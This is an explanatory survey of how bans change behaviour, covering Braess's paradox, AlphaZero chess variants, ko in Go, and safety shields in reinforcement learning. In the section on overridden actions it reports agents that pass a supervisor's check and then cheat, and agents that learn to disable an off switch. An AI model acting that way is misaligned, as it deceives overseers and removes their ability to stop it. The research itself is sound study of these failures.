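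*A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox in Dynamic Nets* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) shows how to keep checking whether a one-way network is vulnerable to Braess's paradox as links disappear. Over a long series of removals from a network with m links, the average work per removal grows only in proportion to m. Removing a link can make a vulnerable network safe but never the reverse, so the program can stop checking once the network is safe. A network counts as vulnerable if some travel times and demand would produce the paradox, though its actual travel times may not.

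In 1983, Steinberg and Zangwill derived necessary and sufficient conditions for Braess's paradox to occur in general road networks, under assumptions they considered reasonable. They concluded that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not.

Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that, as the number of junctions in a random network grows, the probability approaches 1 that removing some set of links at some level of traffic shortens the trip by a constant factor. Because they choose the traffic level and the closures to suit each network, the theorem doesn't imply that most networks suffer from the paradox at their usual traffic, or that closing one particular road is likely to help.

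*Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, by Chung, Young and Zhao, extends this result to many expanders. These well-connected networks have so many paths through their middle that crossing it takes almost no time. The middle works like the zero-delay link in Braess's example, and the delays arise on the roads next to the origin and the destination.

Chung and colleagues shorten the trip by dividing the junctions in the middle into three groups and closing all links between different groups. Drivers can then no longer combine the easily congested roads near the origin with those near the destination. This removes links throughout the network, a much larger intervention than closing one bridge. The theorem also requires the origin and destination to have nearly the same number of links, among other conditions. Large street networks with few bridges and tunnels are not expanders, so the theorem does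 not cover them.

Simulations of small networks give much lower figures than the theorems about large ones. Goncalves Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, assigned each road in Braess's four-junction network a class, like Britain's motorways, A roads and B roads. Each step down in class multiplies the travel time on an empty road by k and the delay per driver by l. They drew these values at random and checked ten million networks for each combination of settings. The share that could show the paradox at some level of traffic was always below 3%. In one comparison, it was 0.16% to 0.50%, versus 6% for networks without road classes. Earlier work on networks without classes found shares of up to 14%.

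These figures are consistent with Valiant and Roughgarden's theorem because the simulations test one given link in a four-junction network, while the theorem allows any set of closures in a very large network. Neither result measures how common the paradox is on real roads, and Goncalves Moreira and Zverovich say so about their own estimates.

They also prove that two designs prevent the paradox entirely in the four-junction network:

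- The lower classes are slower when empty and more easily congested by the same factor (k = l > 1). Braess's example depends on a mix of roads that are quick but easily congested and roads that are slow but unaffected by traffic, which this design rules out.
- The slowest road takes at most twice as long as the fastest when both are empty. Going from A to D through C means using two roads instead of one, so it saves no time on empty roads.

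How common harmful links are also depends on how performance is measured. *The Kemeny-Braess Paradox in Random Graphs* (2026) uses the average time that a walker who turns at random at every junction takes to reach a random destination. In large random networks with n junctions, links that increase this time almost surely exist if the average junction has fewer than about 3.26 · ln n links, and almost surely don't if it has more. Even in dense random networks, however, removing a set of links can help drivers who choose their own routes.

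### Finding the links to close

Deciding which links to close is computationally hard. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, closing nothing leaves the trip at most 4/3 as long as it would be under the best set of closures. Roughgarden proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. If travel times can rise in any way, the same holds with a ratio of n/2, rounded down, where n is the number of junctions.

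The proof for linear travel times starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a network has two paths, between two given pairs of junctions, that share no junction. It adds an origin and a destination and connects them to the network by roads like those in Braess's example. If the two separate paths exist, closing every other road in the original network reduces the trip to 1.5 hours. If they don't, no set of closures gets it below 2 hours. An algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the shortest possible trip could distinguish these cases and so solve the hard problem.

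These results concern the worst case. In *Resolving Braess's Paradox in Random Networks*, Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues designed an algorithm for random networks where the paradox is common. It replaces the middle of the network with direct links that take no time to cross, finds good closures for this simpler network and translates them back to the original. With high probability, trips are then nearly as short as the best closures would make them, although a few drivers might still save a little time by switching routes. The algorithm is efficient if the network is fairly sparse and traffic grows very slowly with the network's size. It can find these closures because of the quick connections through the middle, which also cause the paradox in these networks.

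A city can use tolls instead of searching for links to close. Roughgarden describes a classic rule that charges each driver for the delay they cause to others. In the 4,000-driver example, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on each congested road makes the controller's plan an equilibrium, with an average trip of 64.7 minutes, slightly shorter than with the link closed. However, travel time and tolls together are equivalent to 90 minutes per trip, so drivers benefit only if the city returns the money or spends it on something they value.

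### Predicting harmful links and the spread of rerouted flow

In power grids and water pipes, engineers often worry more about the load on the busiest link than about travel time. *Predicting Braess' Paradox in Supply and Transport Networks* (Manik, Witthaut and Timme, 2022) calls a link Braessian if strengthening it slightly increases that load. The paper gives a way to identify all Braessian links at once, instead of doing a separate calculation for each link.

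They prove that slightly strengthening a link changes the flow on every other link by the same amount as the current in a matching resistor network with a current source across the strengthened link. Swapping the source and the point of measurement in a resistor network does not change the direction of the effect, so one source across the busiest link is enough to identify the Braessian links. Current from this source returns through the rest of the network from the busiest link's end to its start, and the Braessian links are those where it runs in the same direction as the original flow.

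Manik and colleagues also tried a simplified method. For each other link in the network, it considers only the shortest detour that passes through that link and avoids the busiest one. The method worked reasonably well on a square grid, on irregular random networks and on a model power grid with 300 nodes.

Such predictions can help identify a second link to weaken in order to correct an overload. On a 5-by-5 grid, weakening one link by 10% increased the highest load in the network. Weakening a second, Braessian link by the right amount then brought the highest load back to its old level in many cases. In other cases, it did not fully undo the increase, or did so only by overloading a different link.

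The comparison with resistors also indicates how far rerouted flow spreads. On a large uniform grid, the currents from such a source shrink with the square of the distance, so the change in flow is about a quarter as large at twice the distance. This agrees with the polynomial decline that Rebeschini and Tatikonda expect on grids when a single planner routes the goods. Traffic between one origin and one destination follows similar equations while the same roads stay in use. But the proof by Manik and colleagues covers only very small changes in strength, and closing a link can change which roads are in use.

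Where drivers have few alternatives, the effect of a closure may not fade at all. Zverovich and Avineri show that each road in Braess's network can stand for a chain of roads of any length. Suppose each of the four roads in the 4,000-driver example is a chain of ten shorter roads with the same total travel time. Closing the link between C and D then changes the traffic on all 40 shorter roads by 2,000 drivers, including those next to A and B.

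## Chess and Go when a move is banned

Chess is too large to solve like Nim, but researchers can study a ban by training a program with and without the banned move and comparing how it plays. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this for nine rule changes in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, also studied the resulting games.

AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learns a game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the likely result. A search then tries many continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move the search explored most. For each set of rules, Tomašev and colleagues trained a network from scratch for a million steps with the same settings. Each trained program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times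 at one minute per move. To vary the games, it chose the first 20 moves (ten by each player) partly at random, favoring those the search explored more.

Three of the nine changes are bans, and each binds both players:

- No castling. Castling is a single move that takes the king toward a corner, where it is safer, and brings a rook toward the center.
- No castling during each player's first ten moves.
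- No two-square pawn moves. Ordinarily, a pawn may advance two squares on its first move.

### A small effect on the balance

White moves first, which is a slight advantage. The table gives White's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rules | One second per move | One minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling for ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
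| Pawns move one square | 51.6% | 50.3% |

At one minute per move, no ban changed White's score by more than half a percentage point, or five points in 1,000 games, which could be chance. At one second per move, banning castling raised White's score by 1.5 percentage points over 10,000 games, which is too large a rise to be chance.

Most of AlphaZero's games were draws. Feh reports in *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, a forum discussion of the experiment, that 11.8% of the classical games had a winner at one second per move, and 2.1% at one minute. Without castling, White's lead implies that at least 2.6% of the one-minute games had a winner. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, gives the probability that no-castling chess produces fewer draws than classical chess as at least 99.9% for the one-second games and 87% for the one-minute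 games. Limiting pawns to one square per move made draws more common.

Banning castling may have changed the balance between White and Black so little because both players lost the same move. Kai Laskos tested this with two existing networks for Leela Chess Zero, a program inspired by AlphaZero, and posted the results in the computer-chess forum thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* (jp and Laskos, 2019). Draws made up 157 of 200 games of ordinary chess and 153 of 200 games without castling, and White scored about 55% in both matches. But when only Black was unable to castle, White won 98 games, drew 95 and lost 7, a score of 73%. Stefan Pohl, another forum member, had tried the same one-sided ban with the programs Stockfish and Komodo. He used four sets of openings, with 500 games from each, and White won between 55% and 59% of the games in each set.

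Two hundred games are too few to measure small differences. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) simulated studies of ten openings with 290 games each, assuming the openings' true win rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. The opening with the best results was truly the best in only about 44% of the studies. Laskos's difference of four draws is therefore weak evidence, but the effect of the one-sided ban is far too large to be chance.

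White also keeps its advantage when the starting position changes. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish to evaluate all 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and found that White had an advantage in nearly all of them.

### A large effect on the openings

The bans changed the openings much more than the scores. Tomašev and colleagues measured the variety of play by its entropy, the average of −ln p over possible sequences of moves, where p is the probability the network assigns to a sequence before any search. If N sequences are equally likely, the entropy is ln N nats, so each extra nat multiplies the number of sequences by about 2.7.

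The table shows the entropy of the 20 moves that follow two popular first moves by White. In 1. e4, White advances the pawn in front of the king by two squares, and in 1. Nf3, White brings out a knight.

| White's first move | Classical chess | No castling |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 | 23.72 nats (20 billion equally likely sequences) | 27.42 nats (810 billion) |
| 1. Nf3 | 29.54 nats (6.8 trillion) | 28.40 nats (2.2 trillion) |

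Banning castling gave the players about 40 times as many plausible continuations after 1. e4. In classical chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers to answer 1. e4 with the Berlin Defence, a solid opening in which White's main fourth move is to castle. Without castling, this line disappears, and the network spreads its probability over many others. After 1. Nf3, no single line dominated already in classical chess, and the ban slightly reduced variety. Across all first moves, entropy, a measure of this variety, fell from 28.58 to 27.65 nats.

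Without castling, AlphaZero's main line changes five turns before White would have castled. In the Berlin Defence, Black first advances the king's pawn two squares (1... e5). In the main line without castling, Black instead advances a pawn on the other side of the board (1... c5). This line is only one of several that AlphaZero rates as promising, but the separately trained network for a variant that counts stalemate as a win still chose the Berlin Defence.

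The players also look for a substitute for castling and walk the king to safety one square at a time, which fits the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy. In the main line after White opens with the queen's pawn, White's king steps sideways on move 8 and reaches g2 on move 18, next to the square where castling would have put it. Preparing this walk changes other moves. In a game between two professionals who tried the variant, White brought a knight to f3 on move 4, a common move in ordinary chess, but AlphaZero prefers to keep that square free for a pawn that can shelter the king. Kramnik concludes that most specific opening lines no longer work without castling, but that late middlegames and endgames stay the same.

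When castling is banned for only the first ten moves, AlphaZero tends to choose slower openings and castle later. In its main line after 1. e4, Black castles on move 11 and White on move 12.

Banning the two-square pawn advance increased opening variety to 38.95 nats, equivalent to about 32,000 times as many sequences as in classical chess, even though it left fewer legal moves than any other variant. The ban also made some other moves safer. In one AlphaZero line, Black moves a knight to a square where White could normally attack two knights at once by advancing a pawn two squares. White can't do that under the ban, so the knight move is sound.

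Tomašev and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each variant's openings were from classical ones. The divergence was 7.17 nats for the ten-move ban, 13.19 for the full ban on castling and 20.28 for the pawn ban. A divergence of 13.19 means that a typical 20-move opening from the no-castling variant is about 500,000 times less likely under the classical network than under the variant's own, or a little over half as likely per move. Training differences alone could cause some divergence. But the network for the stalemate variant was also trained from scratch, and its divergence was only 2.50 nats, so the bans probably account for most of the larger figures.

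### Fixed openings and piece values

The effect of the ban on castling also depended on the opening. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,000 fast games from each of four openings that experts consider slightly inferior. Without castling, the Chigorin Defence became harder for Black to hold, and the Alekhine Defence produced many more decisive games. The Dutch Defence became no better for White, although White's overall score rose. In the King's Gambit, a risky opening for White, Black kept a substantial advantage, but White's winning chances improved somewhat. An average over all openings can hide changes in individual ones. The comparison leaves out the pawn ban because all four openings use two-square pawn moves.

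Piece values changed less. Tomašev and colleagues estimated them with a simple formula that predicts a game's result from the difference between the players' counts of each kind of piece. With a pawn worth 1, the ban on castling lowered a rook's value from 5.63 to 5.02 and a bishop's from 3.33 to 3.13. The values of knights and queens hardly changed. The rook's drop may not be due to losing castling as a way to bring rooks into play, because rooks were worth even less (4.76) in the stalemate variant, where castling was legal.

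### Weak points of the experiment

Tomašev and colleagues describe only one trained network for each set of rules, so they can't say how much White's score or the piece values would vary between networks trained under the same rules. The 10,000 games reduce only the uncertainty about how that one network plays.

They also assumed that the networks were about equally strong, because they had no outside opponents to test them against. If one variant is harder to learn, its network may make more mistakes, which would produce more decisive games. In a reply posted under ChessBase's *AlphaZero/Kramnik* (2020), Kramnik wrote that AlphaZero played at the same level in every variant and that this had been "Tested in several ways", but he gave no test results.

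AlphaZero also plays well but not perfectly. Draws became more common with more thinking time in every variant, which suggests that perfect play may lead to a draw under all these rules. In that case, the bans would not change the result of perfect play, and the differences in White's score would only reflect how hard each variant is to play. People may also respond differently from AlphaZero. In a no-castling tournament in Chennai in 2020, 89% of games had a winner, but these were fast games between players new to the variant, and no comparison group played ordinary chess.

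### A ban on repeating positions

A newer study shows that a ban on both players can affect one of them more. Chess players can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) proposes that White should lose instead if White completes the repetition. Qi simulated this by removing all such moves from Stockfish's options when it played White.

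Fewer games ended in draws, and both sides won more. When the two sides were equally strong, Black's wins rose more than White's, so White's average score fell. This fits the theory, since taking options away from only one player can't improve the result that player can guarantee. But Qi also found that penalizing repetition by either side increased White's advantage, because Black relies more on repetition to escape bad positions.

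Qi's filter acted only when White chose a move. In its search, Stockfish could still treat a future repetition as a draw, even though the filter would later block it. White could therefore head for a position where it needed a repetition that was banned. Qi considers this effect minor, but an engine that planned for the ban might change its play earlier.

To include the rule in training, Qi built a separate engine that counted a repetition by White as a loss and trained it on more than two million games against itself. It estimated White's starting advantage at about 0.01 pawns, compared with the usual 0.22. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because the engine was much less developed than Stockfish, whose estimates are close to 0.22.

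### How ko makes distant moves worth playing

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a stone by occupying all the points next to it. Sometimes the players could keep capturing single stones back and forth, repeating the same positions. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding an immediate recapture that would repeat the position, so the player has to move elsewhere first.

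Suppose Black has stones at A3, B2, B4 and C3, and White has stones at C2, C4 and D3. White plays at B3 and captures the stone at C3. Without the ko rule, Black could play at C3 again, capture the stone at B3 and restore the original position. Suppose winning this fight is worth 10 points.

1. Black can't retake yet, so Black plays on the far side of the board, threatening to capture stones worth 12 points.
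2. White answers the threat. Ignoring it would let White win the fight by filling C3, but would cost 12 points elsewhere.
3. The board has changed, so Black may now retake at C3. The ko rule then stops White from recapturing at B3.
4. White's largest remaining threat is worth 6 points, and White plays it.
5. Black ignores it and fills B3. Black wins 10 points there and loses 6 elsewhere.

Black played the first threat to make the recapture legal. It gained no points directly, since White answered it. A ban that lasts one turn and covers one point can therefore change the best move anywhere on the board. The outcome depends on how many large threats each player has. If White also had a threat worth 12 points, Black would have to answer it, and White could retake.

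Ko fights also help make it hard to compute who will win. Robson proved in 1983 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete for Go with the basic ko rule on boards of any size, so no efficient algorithm can solve every position, whether or not P = NP. Saffidine (2018), in *Paper “Complexity of Go” by Robson*, attributes this result to captures and to moves on previously occupied points, including ko fights. Ladders, in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group, are also hard to analyze, but they are not enough to prove that Go is EXPTIME-hard. Robson's proof concerns Go with the ko rule, so it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the ban.

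## Experiments with shields and action masks in reinforcement learning

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each set of chess rules, so each network learned under its ban from the start. In other reinforcement-learning experiments, a shield enforces the ban. Researchers can switch the shield on and off, so they can compare how an agent behaves under the ban with how it behaves after the ban is lifted.

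### How a ban spreads backward

As with the car heading for a cliff, a shield must also rule out the states from which the agent can no longer avoid a forbidden one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, describes how a program can find these states from a model of the environment:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
2. Mark every state in which each of the agent's actions could lead to a marked state.
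3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.
4. In every remaining state, block the actions that could lead to a marked state.

Each repetition extends the ban one step further back. Suppose a car must not touch a wall, makes one decision a second, and can brake at 5 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s, it covers 17.5 meters in the first second, so the first round marks that speed as forbidden within 17.5 meters of the wall. Later rounds extend this distance, because a car that hasn't hit the wall after one second may still be in a state that an earlier round marked. The table shows how close to the wall each speed becomes forbidden.

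| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.5 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 15 m/s | 12.5 m | 20 m | 22.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 17.5 m | 30 m | 37.5 m | 40 m |

A fifth round adds nothing. The final distances match the usual formula for braking distance, the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The ban on touching the wall now also rules out driving at 20 m/s within 40 meters of it.

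The shield has to act even earlier than that. A car 55 meters from the wall at 20 m/s can still stop, but if it cruises for another second, it will be 35 meters away and unable to stop in time. The shield therefore blocks cruising at that speed within 60 meters of the wall.

A shield also has to block actions earlier when the agent can't reverse them quickly. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 100-liter water tank that must never become full or empty. Up to 2 liters flow in at each step while the valve is open, and after each change the valve must stay in position for at least three steps. Opening it at 94 liters could fill the tank before the valve can close again, so the shield has to block that action.

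These calculations protect the system only if the model is right. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 meters to stop from 20 m/s. A shield calculated for dry roads would act too late. More generally, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that a shielded agent may break its rules if the model is wrong about which transitions are possible.

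When no model is available, a program can learn one during training. Waga and colleagues designed a shield that blocks actions that have led to trouble before, along with actions that are similar according to the learned model. This simple way of inferring a general rule from individual bans can generalize too far. The standard learning method they started from often classed safe actions as unsafe and blocked exploration the agent needed. They changed it to class two actions as similar only if a long stretch of experience supports this. The resulting shield made training accidents much rarer but did not prevent all of them.

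### How much risk a shield allows

In windy or crowded places, a shield that blocks every action with any risk may leave the agent with few options or none. Many shields therefore allow an action if the chance of reaching a forbidden state within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The review demonstrates the effect of this threshold with a simulated delivery drone that had to fly past buildings. At each step, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps, the drone still flew between the buildings but slightly farther from them. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way around a building. The threshold therefore determined whether the ban on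 crashing changed a small part of the route or most of it.

The zero-risk shield also lowered the final reward, but agents with the two more permissive shields learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent. The permissive shields improved an imperfect search by keeping the agents from spending time on routes that often ended in crashes.

A limit that applies to each decision may not hold for the whole trip. Suppose the limit is 10% and a drone's route offers two shortcuts, each with a 6% risk of a crash. At each shortcut, the shield checks only the risk ahead, so it allows both, and the total risk is 11.6%. A shield could track the risks the drone has already taken, but the review describes such shields as conservative and hard to compute.

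A shield's effect also depends on the agent's alternatives. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested agents that see only part of their surroundings. In one task, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of energy, and the shield made it turn back to recharge whenever going on might leave it stranded. In another, an agent had to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. The shield rarely restricted this agent, and when it did, another move was often just as good (the action gap was close to zero), so the ban made little difference to the reward.

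### Blocking, replacing and masking

An action mask lets the agent choose only from permitted actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two alternatives in which a shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Action replacement can substitute any safe action, while action projection substitutes the one closest to the agent's choice. For example, if a car's speed limit is 50 km/h and the agent chooses 70, replacement might set any permitted speed, but projection sets 50.

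Projection applies the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy to a single action. Its weakness is that requests for 70 and 100 km/h both become 50 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 70 was closer to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. One remedy it describes is a training penalty proportional to the distance between the agent's choice and the safe action.

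Masks are simple to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Replacing forbidden actions works with any algorithm, but according to the review, it can slow exploration and lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action. To avoid this error, the review recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield chose.

Masks often help agents learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents with and without masks in small grid worlds. In a world with slippery ground and lava, masked agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unmasked agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents. In another world, where an adversary chased the agent, the unmasked agent never learned to escape reliably. The difference was smaller in the review's experiment with a hostile second drone,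 where the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but took far longer.

### Agents that ignore overrides and agents that plan around them

Whether a ban changes an agent's choices elsewhere depends partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action MDP. It adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

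P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent itself gives the action. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would act in other states to decide whether to step in.

Langlois and Everitt compare algorithms by how they update Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After a reward R and a move to state s′, Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, shifts this estimate toward

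R + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum assumes that the agent can take its best action in s′, even if a supervisor usually prevents it. The Sarsa algorithm instead uses the value of one particular next action. This can be the action that took place (empirical Sarsa) or an action drawn from the agent's own policy (virtual Sarsa).

They prove a proposition about each approach:

- A policy maximizes the reward the agent actually receives if and only if it is optimal for the environment with overrides.
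- The policy that solves Q-learning's equations is optimal for the environment without overrides.
- The same is true of virtual Sarsa.
- Empirical Sarsa correctly values what will happen after an action, including later overrides, but it chooses the current action as if no override could occur now. Its equations do not always have a solution.

Suppose a supervisor diverts the delivery van from the bridge to the slow side road on 99% of the trips that reach it. Q-learning estimates from the few successful crossings that the bridge takes 2 minutes. It calculates the value of going north as if the van will cross the bridge next time, so it keeps sending the van north, and nearly every trip takes 14 minutes. For an algorithm that maximizes actual reward, the override changes the choice at the depot, and the van goes south, which takes 11 minutes.

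Q-learning is guaranteed to settle on this policy only if the agent keeps taking every action in every state during training. A shield that always blocks an action violates this condition. The agent never learns what the blocked action would have done, so its estimate of the action's value may rest on the starting value or on guesses from similar states.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment where the agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality. Because of a flaw in the reward, cheating earned 1 point more than completing the task, and the real task earned 2 points more than the simulated one. When an agent entered the real task, a supervisor simulated it. If it cheated in the simulation, the supervisor stopped it and it lost 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its 100 training runs.

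| Algorithm | Learned behavior | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Cheats openly in the real task, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (maximizes actual reward) | Passes the supervisor's check, then cheats in the real task | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules, which include a 10% chance that the agent enters the task it didn't choose. An agent that always did the real task honestly would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best for the designer, because their open cheating makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

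Whether ignoring overrides is safer depends on the environment. The experiments also used modified versions of two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In the other, drinking whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored its effect on their future actions, while the other two algorithms avoided it.

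A designer can sometimes choose whether an agent ignores overrides or learns to plan around them. A Q-learning agent ignores an override if the reward is credited to the action that was executed, but treats it as part of the environment, and so plans around it, if the reward is credited to the action the agent requested. The review's advice to credit the executed action therefore makes learning clearer, but it can also leave the agent heading for actions that the shield will block. The designer doesn't have this choice when the supervisor's decision depends on how the agent would behave in other states.

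If the shield will stay in place, planning around it improves performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train behind a safety filter and still approach the best performance possible within the safe states, provided the same filter remains in use afterwards. *FAITH* (2026) tested leaving the filter out of the agent's training. The agent received less reward on its task because it did not adapt to the filter. It also became slightly less safe, perhaps because it proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to train a good filter from the same experience.

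### Removing the shield after training

An agent that has learned to avoid danger by itself might no longer need a shield. Two experiments published in 2022 seem to have conflicting results on whether shielded training produces such agents.

Carr and colleagues shielded agents for the first 1,000 episodes of training in six grid tasks. They then removed the shield, either at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability, and continued training to 5,000 episodes. The agents kept earning more reward than agents that never had a shield. After gradual removal, they earned about as much as agents that kept it. The method of removal affected the number of safety violations much more than it affected reward. The table gives averages over the six tasks, counting at most one violation per episode.

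| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. They used deep Q-learning, with either no shield or one of three shields. One shield blocked actions with a collision risk above 1% and gave no penalty. The other two blocked actions with a risk above 1% (strict) or 50% (lenient) and also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

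| Training | Average reward without shield | Wins without shield | Average reward with shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Blocking only | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

The agents with shields earned more reward during training. Once the shields were removed, they earned less and caused more collisions than the agent that had trained without one. With a shield, all four agents performed about equally well.

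In both experiments, suddenly removing the shield was dangerous. The results differ on whether training with a shield is better or worse than training without one, and several features of the experiments could explain this difference.

Carr's agents kept learning after losing the shield, whereas Könighofer and colleagues interrupted training and tested each policy as it was. An agent that keeps learning can discover that a formerly blocked action is harmful. If the shield is removed gradually, the agent can learn this while the shield still prevents most accidents.

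Carr's tasks were also harder to learn without a shield. In one, a random unshielded policy reached the goal about 1% of the time. In another, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner and averaged −100 points, although the best policy scores 991. The shield helped agents find the goal, and they could still reach it after the shield was removed. In Snake, apples provide frequent rewards, so the unshielded agent learned well and was much harder to outperform.

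Penalty size is a less convincing explanation. In several of Carr's tasks, a collision or a trap lost the agent 1,000 points, but in others it only ended the episode, so the agent lost its chance at a 10-point reward. In the Snake experiment, a win was worth 100 points and a loss was worth -100. Both experiments therefore gave unshielded agents an incentive to avoid accidents, and neither varied the strength of that incentive.

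Agents had more to gain from going near danger in the Snake task than in most of Carr's tasks. All three shielded agents in the table concentrated on making the other snake crash, which meant staying close to it. This strategy worked well while a shield prevented collisions, but poorly without one. The shield had changed the agents' whole approach to the game, including moves it never blocked.

The experiments also used different algorithms. The violation counts from Carr's experiment come from REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns. Könighofer and colleagues used Q-learning, which relies on a value estimate for every action, including actions the agent has never been able to try. An unsafe action can then look harmless because it has never led to a bad result.

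Penalties for blocked actions should correct this, but in Snake they only partly did. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it was harder for the agent to learn what to avoid because the penalties came too early, for moves that might lead to a collision several steps later.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) later separated the effects of blocking and penalties by training agents to reach a goal among obstacles. Some agents trained with a filter that changed unsafe movements as little as possible, some with a penalty for proposing such movements, some with both and some with neither. The experiment then tested each agent in 1,000 random environments.

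| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

As in Snake, an agent trained with a filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than an agent that had never had one. The penalty prevented most of this loss and worked much better than in Snake, possibly because it grew with the distance between the proposed movement and the safe one, while the Snake agents lost 100 points for every blocked action.

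With the filter removed, the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty did only 0.8 percentage points better than the agent trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could be chance. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and made learning faster. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the movements during training, the gap grew to about 4 points (91.7% versus 87.6%). They also used the combined method on a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

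### Shields that interfere as little as possible

Many designers try to keep a shielded policy close to the original one. *Follow the STARs*, a 2025 paper, proves limits on how far the two can differ. Its shields can forbid actions and can also make an agent return to certain states repeatedly, as when a delivery van must keep visiting a charging station.

The shield takes a policy's action probabilities and sets those of unsafe actions to zero. Each time the van passes the turn to the charging station without taking it, the shield adds another γ (the strength of enforcement, not a discount factor) to that turn's weight and then rescales the probabilities. If the van originally takes the turn 1% of the time, the probability after five missed turns is 34% when γ is 0.1 and about 6% when γ is 0.01. The count of missed turns returns to zero once the van takes the turn.

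Let σ be the original policy and σ′ the shielded one. The theorem considers every sequence of events κ of a chosen length after which the agent can still satisfy the rules. For any margin ε above zero, the designer can set the shield's parameters so that

Pr(κ under σ′) > Pr(κ under σ) − ε

The proof assumes that the original policy gives every available action a nonzero probability, that the agent starts where it can still satisfy the rules, and that the designer knows which transitions are possible. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the agent's rewards.

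This theorem limits how much less likely a permitted sequence can become, but not how much more likely. As with the soft optimizer, banning an action the agent chose 99% of the time makes each permitted action a hundred times more likely. The theorem still holds because no permitted action becomes less likely, even though the agent now behaves differently almost every time.

Another theorem in the paper limits changes in both directions. Like the study of policy churn, it measures how much probability moves between actions, but it averages this over the whole run. The designer can make the average as small as desired only if the rules contain no unsafe actions and no actions that the agent must eventually stop taking. The theorem therefore covers the charging station but not an outright ban.

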